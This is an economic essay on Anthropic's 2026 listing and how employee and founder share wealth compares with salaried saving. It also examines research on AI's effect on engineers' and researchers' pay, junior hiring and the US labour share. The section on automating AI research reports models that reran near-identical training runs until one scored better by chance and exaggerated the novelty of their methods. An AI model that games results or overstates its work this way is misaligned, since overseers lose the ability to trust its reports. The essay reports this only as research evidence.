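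The remaining shares can gain or lose a great deal in the meantime. By Fore's account, the price fell from $111.50 at opening to around $88 within days. It was about $120 on 3 December, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026). The average employee has awards on roughly 528,000 shares, so the rise from $88 added nearly $17 million to their value in ten days, equal to 48 years' pay for the engineer on $350,000.

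The share price could fall just as quickly. Gerry Tsoukalas, an Oxford professor whom Cameron interviewed, thinks the valuation assumes that Anthropic "wins at absolutely everything", and points out that the company has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing power. If the shares fell 80% below their offer price, to $16.60, the option holders would still make a large profit on average, because their exercise price is so low. But recent recruits with RSUs would have much less than the company promised them.

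### The founders

Each of the seven co-founders owned between 232 million and 244 million shares before the listing. At $83 a share, those stakes were worth $19–20 billion each and about $140 billion together. A typical founder's stake was about 450 times the average employee's awards, which is consistent with the Norwegian evidence on business owners.

Anthropic's seven founders were apparently the only people who sold existing shares in the offering. According to Anthropic, existing stockholders sold 23,648,646 shares, which is exactly 3,378,378 for each of seven people. EconoTimes reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president, each sold 3.38 million shares. Each sale raised about $280 million. The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day* reports that existing shareholders of the rocket company SpaceX and the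 chip maker Cerebras sold no shares in those companies' offerings earlier in the year.

All seven have pledged to give 80% of their Anthropic equity to philanthropy, worth about $112 billion at the offer price. Each would keep around $4 billion, or 400 times the neighbour's fortune. Most of the giving is still to come. Dario Amodei had put 4.6 million shares, about 2% of his stake, into donor-advised funds by the end of September. He can vote those shares but no longer owns them.

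Benjamin Mann, who defended nine-figure pay for researchers, has been at Anthropic since it began. People often call him a co-founder, but the filing doesn't list him as one, and his stake isn't public.

The founders' wealth sometimes ends up in figures for the staff. Fore's later article puts the combined wealth of employees and founders at $433 billion at the first day's closing price, under a headline saying that staff gained $430 billion overnight. Founders hold more than a third of that. Most of the value also existed before the listing, since investors had paid $58.90 a share in the spring, after adjusting for a later ten-for-one split. At that price the employees' options and RSUs were already worth $165 billion. (Fore's figure of $350 billion for a share price of $88 also looks too low, since the same holdings would be worth about $392 billion.)

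Owning shares has given employees little control. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company formed by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust can choose a majority of the board. Employees also receive a special class of stock, but it lets them vote only on limited matters and gives them no right to money.

### Pay for work and growth in an asset

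The average exercise price of Anthropic's outstanding options is $2.91, which should be close to what a share was worth when the company granted them. The share price has since risen to more than 28 times that. In the earlier example of a start-up engineer, an option on a $5 share was worth $2, or 40% of the share price. At the same ratio, Anthropic's outstanding options were worth about $2.1 billion when granted. Employees can now make $142 billion from them, so more than 98% of the gain comes from the growth in an asset's value. Even if each option counts as pay at the full share price on the day it was granted, pay accounts for less than 4%.

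The RSUs are mostly newer than the options, and pay for work makes up more of their value. If the company had granted all of them at the spring price of $58.90, they would have been worth $60 billion then and have gained $25 billion since. Pay for work would then make up about 28% of the $227 billion total for RSUs and options, and growth the other 72%. The company probably granted many of the RSUs earlier, when the price was lower, so the real share from growth should be higher.

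In the tax records, by contrast, the full value of the RSUs counts as wages, and so does the whole $142 billion if the options are non-qualified. Those records show that the employees were paid extremely well, but not that this was mainly because the company paid them in equity that then rose in price.

One could also count the unvested RSUs, which average $16 million per employee, entirely as pay for staying. Palazzolo asks whether newly rich staff will leave in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* For many of them, these awards are a strong reason to stay for a few more years.

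How much an employee gained depended more on when she received her shares than on what she did to earn them. The table shows what $100,000 of shares was worth by the listing, based on the prices outside investors paid. The first three prices come from Notice.co's *Anthropic Report* (2024) and are adjusted for the stock split.

| Date of the price | Price per share | Value of $100,000 of shares at $83 |
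|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | $0.26 | $32.4 million |
| April 2022 | $1.12 | $7.4 million |
| Early 2024 | $3.00 | $2.8 million |
| Spring 2026 | $58.90 | $141,000 |

If two equally skilled engineers received equal grants, one on joining in early 2024 and the other on joining in spring 2026, the first engineer's shares would thus be worth twenty times the second's. An office manager who joined in 2021 may well be richer than a distinguished researcher who joined in 2026. These gaps are hard to explain by the scarcity of skill, although the early staff did accept a larger risk that their shares would be worth nothing.

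### Compared with saving a salary

Someone with awards worth $10 million, near the median in Hill's model, would keep about $5.5 million after tax. To build up the same amount from salary in five years, at a 5% return, she would have to save $1 million a year. The engineer who saves $100,000 a year would need 27 years. An Anthropic employee who saved $200,000 a year for the five years the company has existed would have only $1.1 million, and most employees have probably worked there for less time.

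The median employee's wealth rises from almost nothing to a little over half of the neighbour's $10 million, if her awards vest and the share price holds. The average employee has about $24 million after tax, more than the neighbour. Someone with $100 million before tax keeps $55 million, enough to fund his way of life several times over. But few employees come close to the $200 million held by the average household in the top 0.1%.

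If Anthropic had paid its employees in cash instead, they would have made almost none of these gains. Suppose an employee received options on 100,000 shares at $2.91, worth about $116,000 when granted. The same amount in cash, taxed at 45% and invested in a fund returning 5% a year, would have grown to roughly $70,000 in two or three years. The options bring in $8 million before tax. She couldn't have used the cash to buy such shares while the company was private.

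### OpenAI, SpaceX and everyone else in technology

OpenAI's staff may be the next to see their company list. Their stock pay averaged $1.5 million in 2025, according to a *New York Times* report cited in Tech Brew's *The new tech elite is here*. Companies usually record such pay at the shares' value on the day they are granted, so this figure, unlike Anthropic's $44 million, mostly excludes later growth in the share price. Somebody who received that much every year and kept $825,000 of it after tax could save it all, live on her salary, and overtake the neighbour in the twentieth year, even if her shares never beat a fund. Few people will keep such a job for twenty years, and the average is probably well above what most employees get.

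SpaceX listed in June 2026 at a higher valuation than Anthropic, $1.77 trillion, but raised less money. How much employees gain from a listing depends on how much of the company they own and how many of them share it, as well as on the valuation. Bloomberg puts the fortune of Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, at $900 billion, nearly four times the value of all the options and RSUs at Anthropic.

The boom has made it harder for technology workers without such shares to catch up. Tech Brew describes people in San Francisco on $180,000 a year who feel insecure beside staff at the AI companies. Their insecurity is partly envy, but the newly rich also compete with them for housing. The city's median home sold for $1.7 million in May, 16% more than a year before, and the average flat rented for $3,827 a month, about a quarter of a $180,000 salary before tax.

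Anthropic is also one company chosen with hindsight. Employees of start-ups that failed made the same bet, but their options get little coverage. The start-up engineer with $40,000 of options at an exercise price of $5 would make about $2.75 million if her employer's shares rose as much as Anthropic's have since the average grant. If one start-up in 70 did that well and the other 69 failed, her options would be worth on average what the company said they were, but she would have a 99% chance of getting nothing. A venture capital fund can buy shares in all 70, while she can choose only one employer at a time and perhaps four or five in a career.

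Anthropic's outside investors did at least as well as its staff, and they own far more of the company. Employees' awards make up 15% of the fully diluted shares, the founders hold 9%, and a charitable fund set up by the company has about 5%. Buyers in the listing and the private sale have 8%. The other 63%, worth around $960 billion at the offer price, belongs mostly to earlier investors, though it includes any shares that employees already own. Those who invested $125 million in May 2021 would have $40 billion if they kept all their shares. The actor Ashton Kutcher's venture firm invested $435 million, and Cameron reports that its stake is now worth around $7 billion.

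The listing therefore moved several thousand workers towards or past the neighbour, but it added several times as much to the wealth of people and companies that already had capital to invest. The listing is not evidence that the gap between workers and owners as groups has narrowed.

### Whether other well-paid workers have a cushion

Most technology workers own some shares, even if they never worked for a company like Anthropic. *The betrayal behind the data-center backlash* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarises research by Morgan Stanley economists, who argue that owning shares protects these workers from AI. People in the occupations most exposed to AI have median pay of $97,000, compared with $46,000 in the least exposed, and they tend to live in households with large share portfolios. The top fifth of earners own shares worth $49.8 trillion, six times their yearly labour income of $8.3 trillion.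 The bottom 40% own shares worth about one year's pay.

The bank calculates that a household in the top group needs its portfolio to rise 4% to make up for a 1% fall in labour income. For the group as a whole, that means a gain of $2 trillion to offset a loss of $83 billion a year. These figures make sense if households spend about 4% of any gain in wealth each year, so that a one-off gain of $2 trillion replaces the lost income indefinitely. A good year for shares could easily offset a small loss of pay, but the portfolio would have to grow fivefold to offset the loss of all pay.

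The averages also reflect people who are older and richer than most engineers. Households over 55 own 79% of directly held shares and funds. The engineer on $350,000 has a net worth, including her part of the house, of $500,000, less than one and a half times her yearly pay. To replace 1% of her income on the same terms, she would need a gain of $87,500, or more than 17% of everything she owns. Making up for a 10% pay cut would take a gain of $875,000.

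It also matters which shares an engineer owns. If AI replaces engineers and makes its owners rich, shares in AI companies should rise as her pay falls, so an Anthropic employee's stock insures her against losing pay to the AI she is helping to build. If the AI boom collapses, she could lose both her job and her savings, as Enron's employees did. Morgan Stanley expects AI-related companies to supply nearly 40% of the growth in large American companies' earnings this year and next, so a fund that holds shares in those large companies gives other engineers a weaker form of the same insurance. An engineer whose savings are mostly in shares of a software company that AI is displacing has no such protection.

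## Whether AI is raising or lowering pay in software and AI research

AI appears to be lowering pay slightly in software and other office jobs, mainly for junior staff, and companies are hiring fewer young people into these jobs. Experienced engineers have lost little so far. AI has sped up work at frontier AI labs but still does badly at open-ended research, so experienced researchers remain hard to replace.

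Most studies of how AI affects jobs start by measuring exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that a language model could do or speed up. Software development scores high and construction scores low. Economists then compare how jobs with high and low exposure changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. AI could replace workers in a highly exposed job or make them more productive, and hiring and pay are the best evidence of which is happening.

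### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow a fixed set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of employees aged 22–25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. The most exposed jobs therefore had 19% fewer young workers than if they had grown as fast as the others. Total employment in this age group fell by only 2%, because growth in other jobs made up for most of the loss. There was no such gap among experienced workers, and employment of people aged 35–49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%.

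The shortfall comes from employers hiring fewer young people into jobs exposed to AI. Those already in such jobs have become less likely to leave or lose them, but young engineers still looking for work have fewer openings to apply for.

How people use AI in a job seems to matter too. Anthropic publishes data on which tasks people give its model Claude and whether they hand over the whole task or work on it with the model. Among 22–25-year-olds, employment fell by about 10% for each standard deviation by which an occupation leaned towards handing tasks over. Working with the model had no clear link to young people's employment, and among workers aged 41–49 it was associated with slightly faster job growth. This is the study's most direct evidence that AI replaces some workers and complements others, though it is only a correlation.

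Brynjolfsson and colleagues caution that they have not shown that AI caused the decline. When they adjust for the share of people in each occupation who have a degree, the gap between the groups most and least exposed to AI shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9. This adjustment may remove part of AI's real effect, if AI is good at exactly the things that colleges teach, or it may correctly remove the effect of the pandemic, if that left recent graduates less well prepared. AI's effect could be anywhere between the two figures.

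The pandemic also distorted the trend, because exposed jobs boomed in 2020 and then declined. By November 2022 they had returned to their pre-pandemic level relative to other jobs. They have since fallen about 17 points further, which a return to normal can't explain.

ADP's clients are also larger than the average firm and employ more people in exposed jobs. In a national Census survey covering 2022–2024, the gap for young workers was only 2 points, compared with 13 in the ADP records. But in professional, information and financial services, the gaps in the two sources were similar, at 21 and 23 points. Many software jobs are in these industries, so the ADP figures are probably a better guide for engineers than for the whole economy.

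The overall result hardly changes when the study leaves out computer occupations, so a slump in technology hiring can't be the whole explanation. This supports the result for office work in general, but it doesn't settle what happened in software. Technology companies cut back in 2022 and 2023 after hiring heavily in the pandemic, and from 2022 a change in tax law stopped American companies from immediately deducting the cost of developing software. Both could have reduced hiring of junior engineers even without AI.

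### What happened to pay

In the ADP records, changes in base pay have varied little with exposure to AI. But base pay leaves out bonuses and shares, and a change in the mix of workers can hide a fall in pay. Suppose a firm has five junior engineers earning $120,000 each and five senior engineers earning $200,000 each. If two juniors leave and the firm doesn't replace them, average pay rises from $160,000 to $170,000, although nobody got a raise.

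Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore looked separately at people who stayed with the same firm and at new hires. Among those who stayed, pay rose slightly more slowly in exposed jobs. Starting pay for young people had no clear link to exposure. Young software developers' pay grew somewhat faster than older developers' for a while, but the researchers suspect this was partly because firms had stopped hiring the lowest-paid young developers.

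*The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) found clearer losses. It used official wage statistics for 431 occupations in industries such as information, finance and professional services. It compared occupations within the same industry and year to remove the effects of industry-wide changes, such as higher interest rates, and adjusted for how easily people can do each job from home. Wages in jobs with high and low exposure to AI moved in parallel until 2022, after which wages in the more exposed jobs fell behind.

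The study measures wages in natural logarithms, as economists usually do. A difference of 0.01 is called a log point and is close to 1%. For larger differences, the exact percentage is

e^d − 1

where d is the difference in logarithms. In 2025, going from no exposure to full exposure lowered the logarithm of the wage by 0.083. The gap in exposure between the 10th and the 90th percentile is about 0.6, and 0.6 × 0.083 is 0.05. Wages at the 90th percentile had therefore fallen about 4.9% relative to wages at the 10th.

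Azar and colleagues then used a database of online CVs and job advertisements to compare occupations within the same firm. The table shows how pay in highly exposed jobs has changed since 2022 relative to pay in jobs with low exposure.

| Measure of pay | Latest year | 90th percentile of exposure relative to the 10th |
|---|---|---|
| Median hourly wage, official statistics | 2025 | −4.9% |
| Advertised pay | 2026 | −8.7% |
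| Starting pay, all positions | 2026 | −10.8% |
| Starting pay, junior positions | 2026 | −7.5% |
| Starting pay, mid-level positions | 2026 | −3.2% |
| Starting pay, senior positions | 2026 | −1.8% (may be zero) |

These are all relative changes. If wages in the least exposed jobs rose 3% after inflation, a relative fall of 4.9% would leave wages in the most exposed jobs about 2% lower than in 2022. If wages in the least exposed jobs rose 10%, workers in the most exposed jobs would still earn more than in 2022.

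Pay for new positions has fallen more than pay in general, presumably because firms find it easier to offer new hires less than to cut existing employees' salaries. The general fall could therefore grow to match the fall for new positions over time, but it hasn't grown steadily. In the official statistics, it was 6.7% in 2024 and 4.9% in 2025.

The 10.8% probably overstates the fall in pay for any particular kind of job. It is larger than the separate falls for junior, mid-level and senior positions, so some of it must come from a changing mix of positions or from differences between the samples. The 4.9% is also uncertain, because it depends on how the study weights different jobs. For the same difference in exposure, the average fall since 2022 is 4.6% with the weights that make exposed and unexposed jobs more comparable, about 1.3% without them, and nearly 7% with another weighting method.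 The estimate is a fall in every version, however, and starting pay fell most in the information sector, which includes software publishers.

The two teams agree that the most junior workers have lost most, but disagree about how. In the payroll data, young people lose jobs while pay barely changes, whereas the wage study finds lower pay but no fall in total employment. The employment results are easy to reconcile, since 22–25-year-olds make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample and their losses would hardly show in a total. The disagreement about starting pay is harder to explain. Payroll records give the salary an employer actually pays, while the wage study's CV database estimates most starting salaries from advertisements, visa applications and websites such as Levels.fyi. However, the wage study compares jobs within the same firm, which should remove more of the other influences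 on pay.

Losses of this size are small for an experienced engineer. A 4.9% cut to a $200,000 salary costs her $9,800, or about $5,400 after 45% tax, which reduces savings of $100,000 a year by about a twentieth. A new graduate loses more if she can't find a job for the first three years of a thirty-year career. Saving the same $100,000 a year at a 5% return, she ends up with $5.5 million instead of $6.6 million, because the earliest savings have the most time to grow.

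### Fewer outside offers

Workers in exposed jobs have also become less likely to change employers. Azar and colleagues find that the yearly rate of moving directly to another job fell by 2.8 percentage points more at the 90th percentile of exposure than at the 10th, a drop equal to 29% of the earlier rate. The number of people leaving for long spells without work didn't rise noticeably.

AI could lower pay even where it has replaced nobody. High pay depends on other employers making offers, and someone who expects no other offers is less likely to leave for a small raise. In the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI, a 1% increase in advertised pay reduced the rate at which people left by about 5.2% before ChatGPT's release and by 2.9% afterwards.

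In a standard model of employers' bargaining power, the value a worker adds exceeds her wage by the fraction

1 / (2 × elasticity)

where the elasticity is the 5.2 or the 2.9. The excess therefore rose from about 10% of the wage to 17%. If the worker's output stayed the same, her wage would be 6% lower, and the difference would go to her employer's owners. Azar and colleagues offer this as an illustration, since real employers don't set pay by a formula. It does show how AI could widen the gap between workers and owners without taking over any jobs.

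Workers who list generative AI skills in their profiles start on 8–9% more than others in the same occupation, firm and city. But starting pay has fallen where a larger share of workers have those skills. An engineer can therefore gain by learning to use AI before her colleagues do, and engineers may still earn less once all of them have learned it. (People choose what to put in their profiles, so neither figure is a clean estimate of what AI skills do to pay.)

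### The college wage premium

Most engineers have degrees, so the pay of graduates in general is relevant to them. Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* quotes the abstract of another paper by Azar and colleagues, in which the log wage premium for graduates falls from 0.626 in 2022 to 0.575 in 2026. This means graduates went from earning 87% more than other workers to earning 78% more, a fall of about 5% in their relative pay.

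The paper links roughly 28% of this fall to AI. By 2026, going from no exposure to full exposure lowered wages by 0.086, or about 8%. To account for 28% of the fall, the average graduate's job must be about 0.17 more exposed than the average non-graduate's, which gives

0.17 × 0.086 ≈ 0.014

out of a total fall of 0.051. AI exposure would thus explain a relative loss of about 1.4% for graduates, and other causes would explain the remaining 3.6%.

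Even the 1.4% estimate may overstate AI's effect. The paper describes its results as noncausal, and the economist Tyler Cowen, who posted the abstract, doesn't think AI is driving the change. The premium also stopped growing long before ChatGPT. *What happened to the college wage premium?* (McKay, 2025) describes a large rise in the 1980s and 1990s followed by stagnation, as demand for graduates slowed relative to demand for people with a high-school education. AI may have added to a trend already under way. The estimate also comes from the same team as the wage study, so it doesn't independently confirm that study's findings.

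### More code, but not much more software

AI has neither raised engineers' pay a lot nor eliminated many of their jobs, though either might be expected if it made them several times more productive. One reason may be that writing code is only part of making software. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise to match. MIT Sloan reports their results in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

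At the top of that range, engineers produced 2.8 times as much code for 1.3 times as many releases, so more than twice as much code went into each one. A simple formula for this is

output = code^s

where s is the weight of coding in the finished product and everything else stays the same. Since 2.8^0.25 is about 1.3, coding has a weight of roughly a quarter. The rest presumably includes deciding what to build, reviewing the code, and finding people who want to use it.

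The effect on jobs depends on how much more software people buy when it becomes cheaper. If each engineer produces 30% more and companies pass the whole saving on to customers, prices fall by 23%. Companies then need 12% fewer engineers if customers buy 14% more software, but 30% more engineers if customers buy 69% more. The flat downloads suggest demand for more releases is weak so far, at least for the kind of software in the study. But download counts don't include companies' internal software, and people may take years to find uses for cheap software.

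### How much AI speeds up AI research

AI labs are trying harder to automate AI researchers' work than anyone else's. Researchers may therefore be less safe than they seem, even though AI companies want as much of their output as they can get.

The evaluation organisation METR investigated how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic over 11 weeks between August and October 2026. It studied data on computing power, staffing and the performance of unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

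According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), "before" means March 2024 to October 2025, and the plausible range is about 1.3 to 3 times the pace in that period. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Lorica adds that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other labs' models. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help competitors.

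Anthropic's staff also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, calculates from this that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He assumes that today's code is as good and as concise as the old code, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. By the formula above, eight times as much code doubles output if coding has a weight of one third, and raises it by about 70% if the weight is one quarter.

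We can't tell from faster progress alone whether researchers will earn more. Researchers become more valuable if AI lets each of them test twice as many ideas and a person still has to choose the ideas. If AI does the research itself, progress speeds up just as much, but researchers contribute less and less. The amount of research AI can do without a person is better evidence of whether researchers' pay will rise.

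### What AI can't yet do alone

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an experiment in which Epoch AI gave two models a complete research project, which was to invent a new method for the later stages of training an AI system. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on a graphics chip and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with a method that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen.

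On a generous reading, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's improvement, but its method made training much slower, and adjusting for this lowers the figure to 15%. Anthropic's Fable 5 produced no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and both exaggerated how new their methods were. Newer models that had probably been trained on the human paper did better but still didn't match the human method, so models seem to have trouble both coming up with ideas and carrying them out.

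The false claims matter for pay because a lab that has to check everything an AI system reports about its research needs people who are good enough to spot the mistakes. It will need more of them as AI produces more research, but that need would shrink quickly if the models became more reliable.

AI does much better when the goal is clear and easy to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents work on ten known faults in small AI models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The faults were already well described, and the agents could measure whether a method worked. A researcher whose main skill is improving a score someone else chose therefore has more to fear from AI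 than one who decides which problem to work on.

Most research jobs mix both kinds of work. Epoch AI also tested models on its own staff's regular tasks, which include planning research projects and graphic design. The best two models scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A model that does two thirds of a task well can save its user a lot of time, but someone still has to work out which third is wrong and fix it.

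The labs may already need fewer beginners. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. Internships at OpenAI are likely to be scarce, though young AI PhDs were queuing at the company's conference booth to meet its recruiters. Brown's preference fits the payroll data on young workers, but it is one researcher's view and not a measure of hiring.

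### Computing costs and staff costs

Labs spend far more on computing power than on people. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, 58% of its revenue, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile that draws on the company's securities filing. The profile doesn't include staff spending, but one can estimate it.

Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $0.6 billion, so its operating costs were $17.5 billion. After subtracting computing and about $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations, $5.7 billion is left for staff, marketing and everything else. Even if all of that went to staff, Anthropic would have spent 1.7 times as much on computing as on staff.

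The true ratio is probably much higher. The company also publishes an adjusted margin of 15%, which leaves out share-based pay and charitable charges. On that basis its costs were $14.4 billion, $3.1 billion less than the full amount. About $2 billion of the difference is the donations, so share-based pay was around $1.1 billion. If the 5,300 employees also earned an average of $400,000 a year in cash, that would add $0.5 billion a quarter. Staff would then cost about $1.6 billion, a sixth of what computing cost. (Private companies often postpone recording part of the cost of their RSUs until they list, so the share-based pay may be too low.)

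With staff costs this low, saving on wages is a weak reason for a lab to automate research. Anthropic would have cut its operating costs by about 5% if it had replaced half of its staff at no cost. Speed is a much stronger reason, because a lab can gain far more by getting ahead of its rivals than by saving on salaries.

The same figures support Mann's argument for nine-figure pay packages. Computing spending of $9.9 billion a quarter comes to $39 billion a year, or more than $7 million per employee. Someone who makes all that computing 1% more productive is worth about $390 million a year to the company. Anthropic spent $4.4 billion on computing in the first nine months of 2025 and $18.8 billion in the same months of 2026, so the same 1% improvement became worth about four times as much. But much of this computing serves customers instead of research, and few people can improve all of it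 at once.

Whether more computing keeps raising the value of researchers depends on how easily one can replace the other (the elasticity of substitution). Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this from data on four leading labs using two models. In their basic model, computing and research staff are substitutes. In the other, which assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models, they are strong complements. That assumption resembles Epoch AI's explanation for superstar pay, which is that a lab can run only a few large experiments and needs people who choose them well. With data from only four labs, it is hard to say which model is right.

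OpenAI's experience is also consistent with both. The number of experiments per researcher there has risen since January 2025 and reached a record in August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI says the increase coincided with wider use of its coding agent, Codex, and with more available computing power. A researcher who can run more experiments is more productive, but the lab also needs fewer researchers to run any given number. OpenAI expects that computing power, or the tasks hardest to automate, could become the limit. If computing power is the limit, good judgement about how to use it becomes more valuable, but this protects researchers only while their judgement is better than the models'.

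### How senior pay can rise while juniors can't get hired

Suppose a software project brings in $1.2 million a year and needs one senior engineer and four juniors, who earn $150,000 each. After paying the juniors, the firm has $600,000 left for the senior engineer and everything else. If AI can do the juniors' work for $100,000, the firm lays them off and has $1.1 million left. Every firm then wants to run more such projects, and each project needs a senior engineer, so competition between firms raises senior engineers' pay, by up to $500,000 each.

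She may not get the extra money. If competition drives the price of the project down to $700,000, customers get all of it and the firm again has $600,000 left. If senior engineers are plentiful, the firm's owners may keep the extra money. Once AI can do her part for another $100,000, no firm will pay her much more than that.

This explanation requires senior people to know something that AI doesn't. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that this is tacit knowledge, which people pick up from practice, rather than codified knowledge, which they can learn from textbooks and written procedures. A new graduate has mostly codified knowledge, and language models learn from the same books. Experienced workers have had faster job growth in occupations that rely more on tacit knowledge, even after adjusting for education. Beginners have had slower job growth in occupations that rely more on codified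 knowledge, but that link is too weak to be sure of after the same adjustment.

Rank seems to protect pay better than age does. Azar and colleagues found that pay fell for junior staff of every age, with the largest estimated fall among those over 40.

Fewer juniors today also means fewer senior engineers later. If a senior career lasts 25 years, 4% of senior engineers retire each year, and former juniors replace them. If 20% fewer juniors moved up each year for ten years, the profession would have 8% fewer senior engineers. That would help those who remain demand higher pay, provided AI can't do their work by then. It would also widen the pay gap between engineers who got in before hiring slowed and those who didn't.

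### What would show that AI is replacing senior people

If AI were starting to replace experienced engineers, their starting pay in jobs exposed to AI should be clearly falling. The estimated fall for senior positions so far is 1.8%, but the true change may be zero, and the fall was clearer in 2023 than it has been since. Employment of experienced workers in exposed jobs should also be falling behind employment in other jobs, but it isn't.

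Azar and colleagues found that senior workers in exposed jobs have become less likely to leave their employers, in every age group studied, and respond less to differences in advertised pay. This may be a warning sign for their wages, because the same changes came with lower wages among juniors. Senior staff may be staying because they are content or because they are getting fewer offers.

What AI labs offer experienced outside researchers would be more informative than what current staff earn. Packages often run for four years and rise with the share price, so staff can keep earning very high pay long after the lab has stopped offering it to new hires. Staff's share of total costs would be a poor guide, because it falls whenever spending on computing grows faster than spending on staff, even if every researcher gets a raise.

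The clearest technical sign would be a model that invents a training method as good as one that humans developed and it has never seen, and reports the results honestly enough that nobody has to redo the work. The amount of code AI writes is much weaker evidence, because researchers can still be the bottleneck however much code it writes.

Senior researchers' pay might fall with little warning. If the premium for a scarce skill can disappear as suddenly as Restrepo's model allows, their pay could keep rising until shortly before it falls.

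## Whether income is shifting from workers to owners across the economy

Software engineers and AI researchers receive only a small part of all pay in the economy. Wages and benefits for all American employees came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). 2026 is on track to be the first year with a share below half since records began in 1929. Much of the rest replaces worn-out equipment or goes to the government rather than to owners of capital. On a cautious measure, owners' share of net income has still risen by almost 6 percentage points since 2000, and the largest jump came in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

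### Measuring the labour share

Gross domestic income is all the income from a year's production. In a hypothetical economy where it totals 100, employees get 50, depreciation (the wear and ageing of buildings, machines and software) accounts for 17, and the government gets 7 in production taxes, such as sales taxes and tariffs. The remaining 26 goes to profits, interest, rent and the self-employed.

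Labour's share of income in the same economy depends on how it is measured. If gross income is 100 and labour receives 50, its share is 50%. But some gross income only replaces old machines, which makes nobody richer, and some is sales tax, which isn't income to an owner. Excluding both leaves net income of 76, of which labour receives 66%. If 7 of the 26 that remains after labour's 50 goes to self-employed people, and all of that is pay for their work, labour's share is 75%.

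The American figures are close to these. DiSalvo and York, in *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, put employees' pay in the second quarter of 2026 at 50.4% of gross income and 68.3% of net income. Capital income (profits, interest and rent) was 22.6% of net income, and the self-employed received 9.1%. Both authors work for the Tax Foundation, a think tank that generally argues for lower taxes on business and investment.

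Their net figure slightly overstates labour's share because it counts profits after corporate income tax but pay before personal income tax. With corporate tax added back, labour receives 66% of net income and capital 25%.

Most headlines use a different labour share series, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It covers nonfarm businesses, which produce about 76% of GDP, and excludes government, non-profit institutions and owner-occupied housing. The share was about 54% early in 2026 and fell to 52.8% in the second quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

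The bureau has to estimate how much of a self-employed person's income is pay, so it assumes that she earns the same per hour as employees in the same sector. Suppose employees average $45 an hour and a freelance AI consultant makes $500,000 from 2,000 hours of work. The bureau would count $90,000 of that as labour income and $410,000 as capital income, even though she may own no capital except a laptop.

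DiSalvo and York estimate that this method assigned less than a fifth of self-employment income to capital in 1990 and assigns about half today. If the true split hasn't changed, the method alone has lowered the bureau's labour share by roughly 2.5 percentage points, about a quarter of the share's fall from its 1990s average of 61.7% (Scheid, 2026, *Labor share of economic growth hits new low*).

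| Measure | What it covers | Labour share in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' pay as a share of gross domestic income | Whole economy | 49.6% (third quarter) |
| Nonfarm business labour share | About 76% of GDP, with estimated pay for the self-employed | 52.8% (second quarter) |
| Employees' pay as a share of net income | Whole economy, without depreciation, production taxes and corporate tax | 68.3% (second quarter) |

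Net income is a better measure than gross income of who gets richer, and AI makes the difference more important because chips lose their value quickly. If depreciation in the invented economy rises from 17 to 19 and pay falls from 50 to 48, labour's share of gross income falls by 2 points, but its share of net income falls by less than 1 point. Owners are no better off, because the extra 2 only replaces hardware.

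### The fall since the pandemic

For most of the later twentieth century, the bureau's labour share stayed near 63%. It started to fall in the early 2000s, dropped sharply in the financial crisis and stabilised in the 2010s. The New York Fed's *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (June 2026) finds that it has since fallen to 1.6 percentage points below its pre-pandemic level.

Labour's share of income normally moves with the business cycle. In a recession, profits fall faster than pay, so labour's share rises. It then falls as profits recover, and before 2000 it usually rose again late in an expansion, when firms had to compete for workers. After the recessions of 2001 and 2008, the share fell more steeply and did not rise again late in the expansions.

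The pandemic episode looked more like the older pattern, with the labor share rising sharply, declining modestly and then staying flat. The New York Fed's economists see little evidence that this episode will differ from earlier ones. But they wrote before the second-quarter figures, when the share fell from 53.7% to 52.8%, so the flat stretch seems to have ended in a decline.

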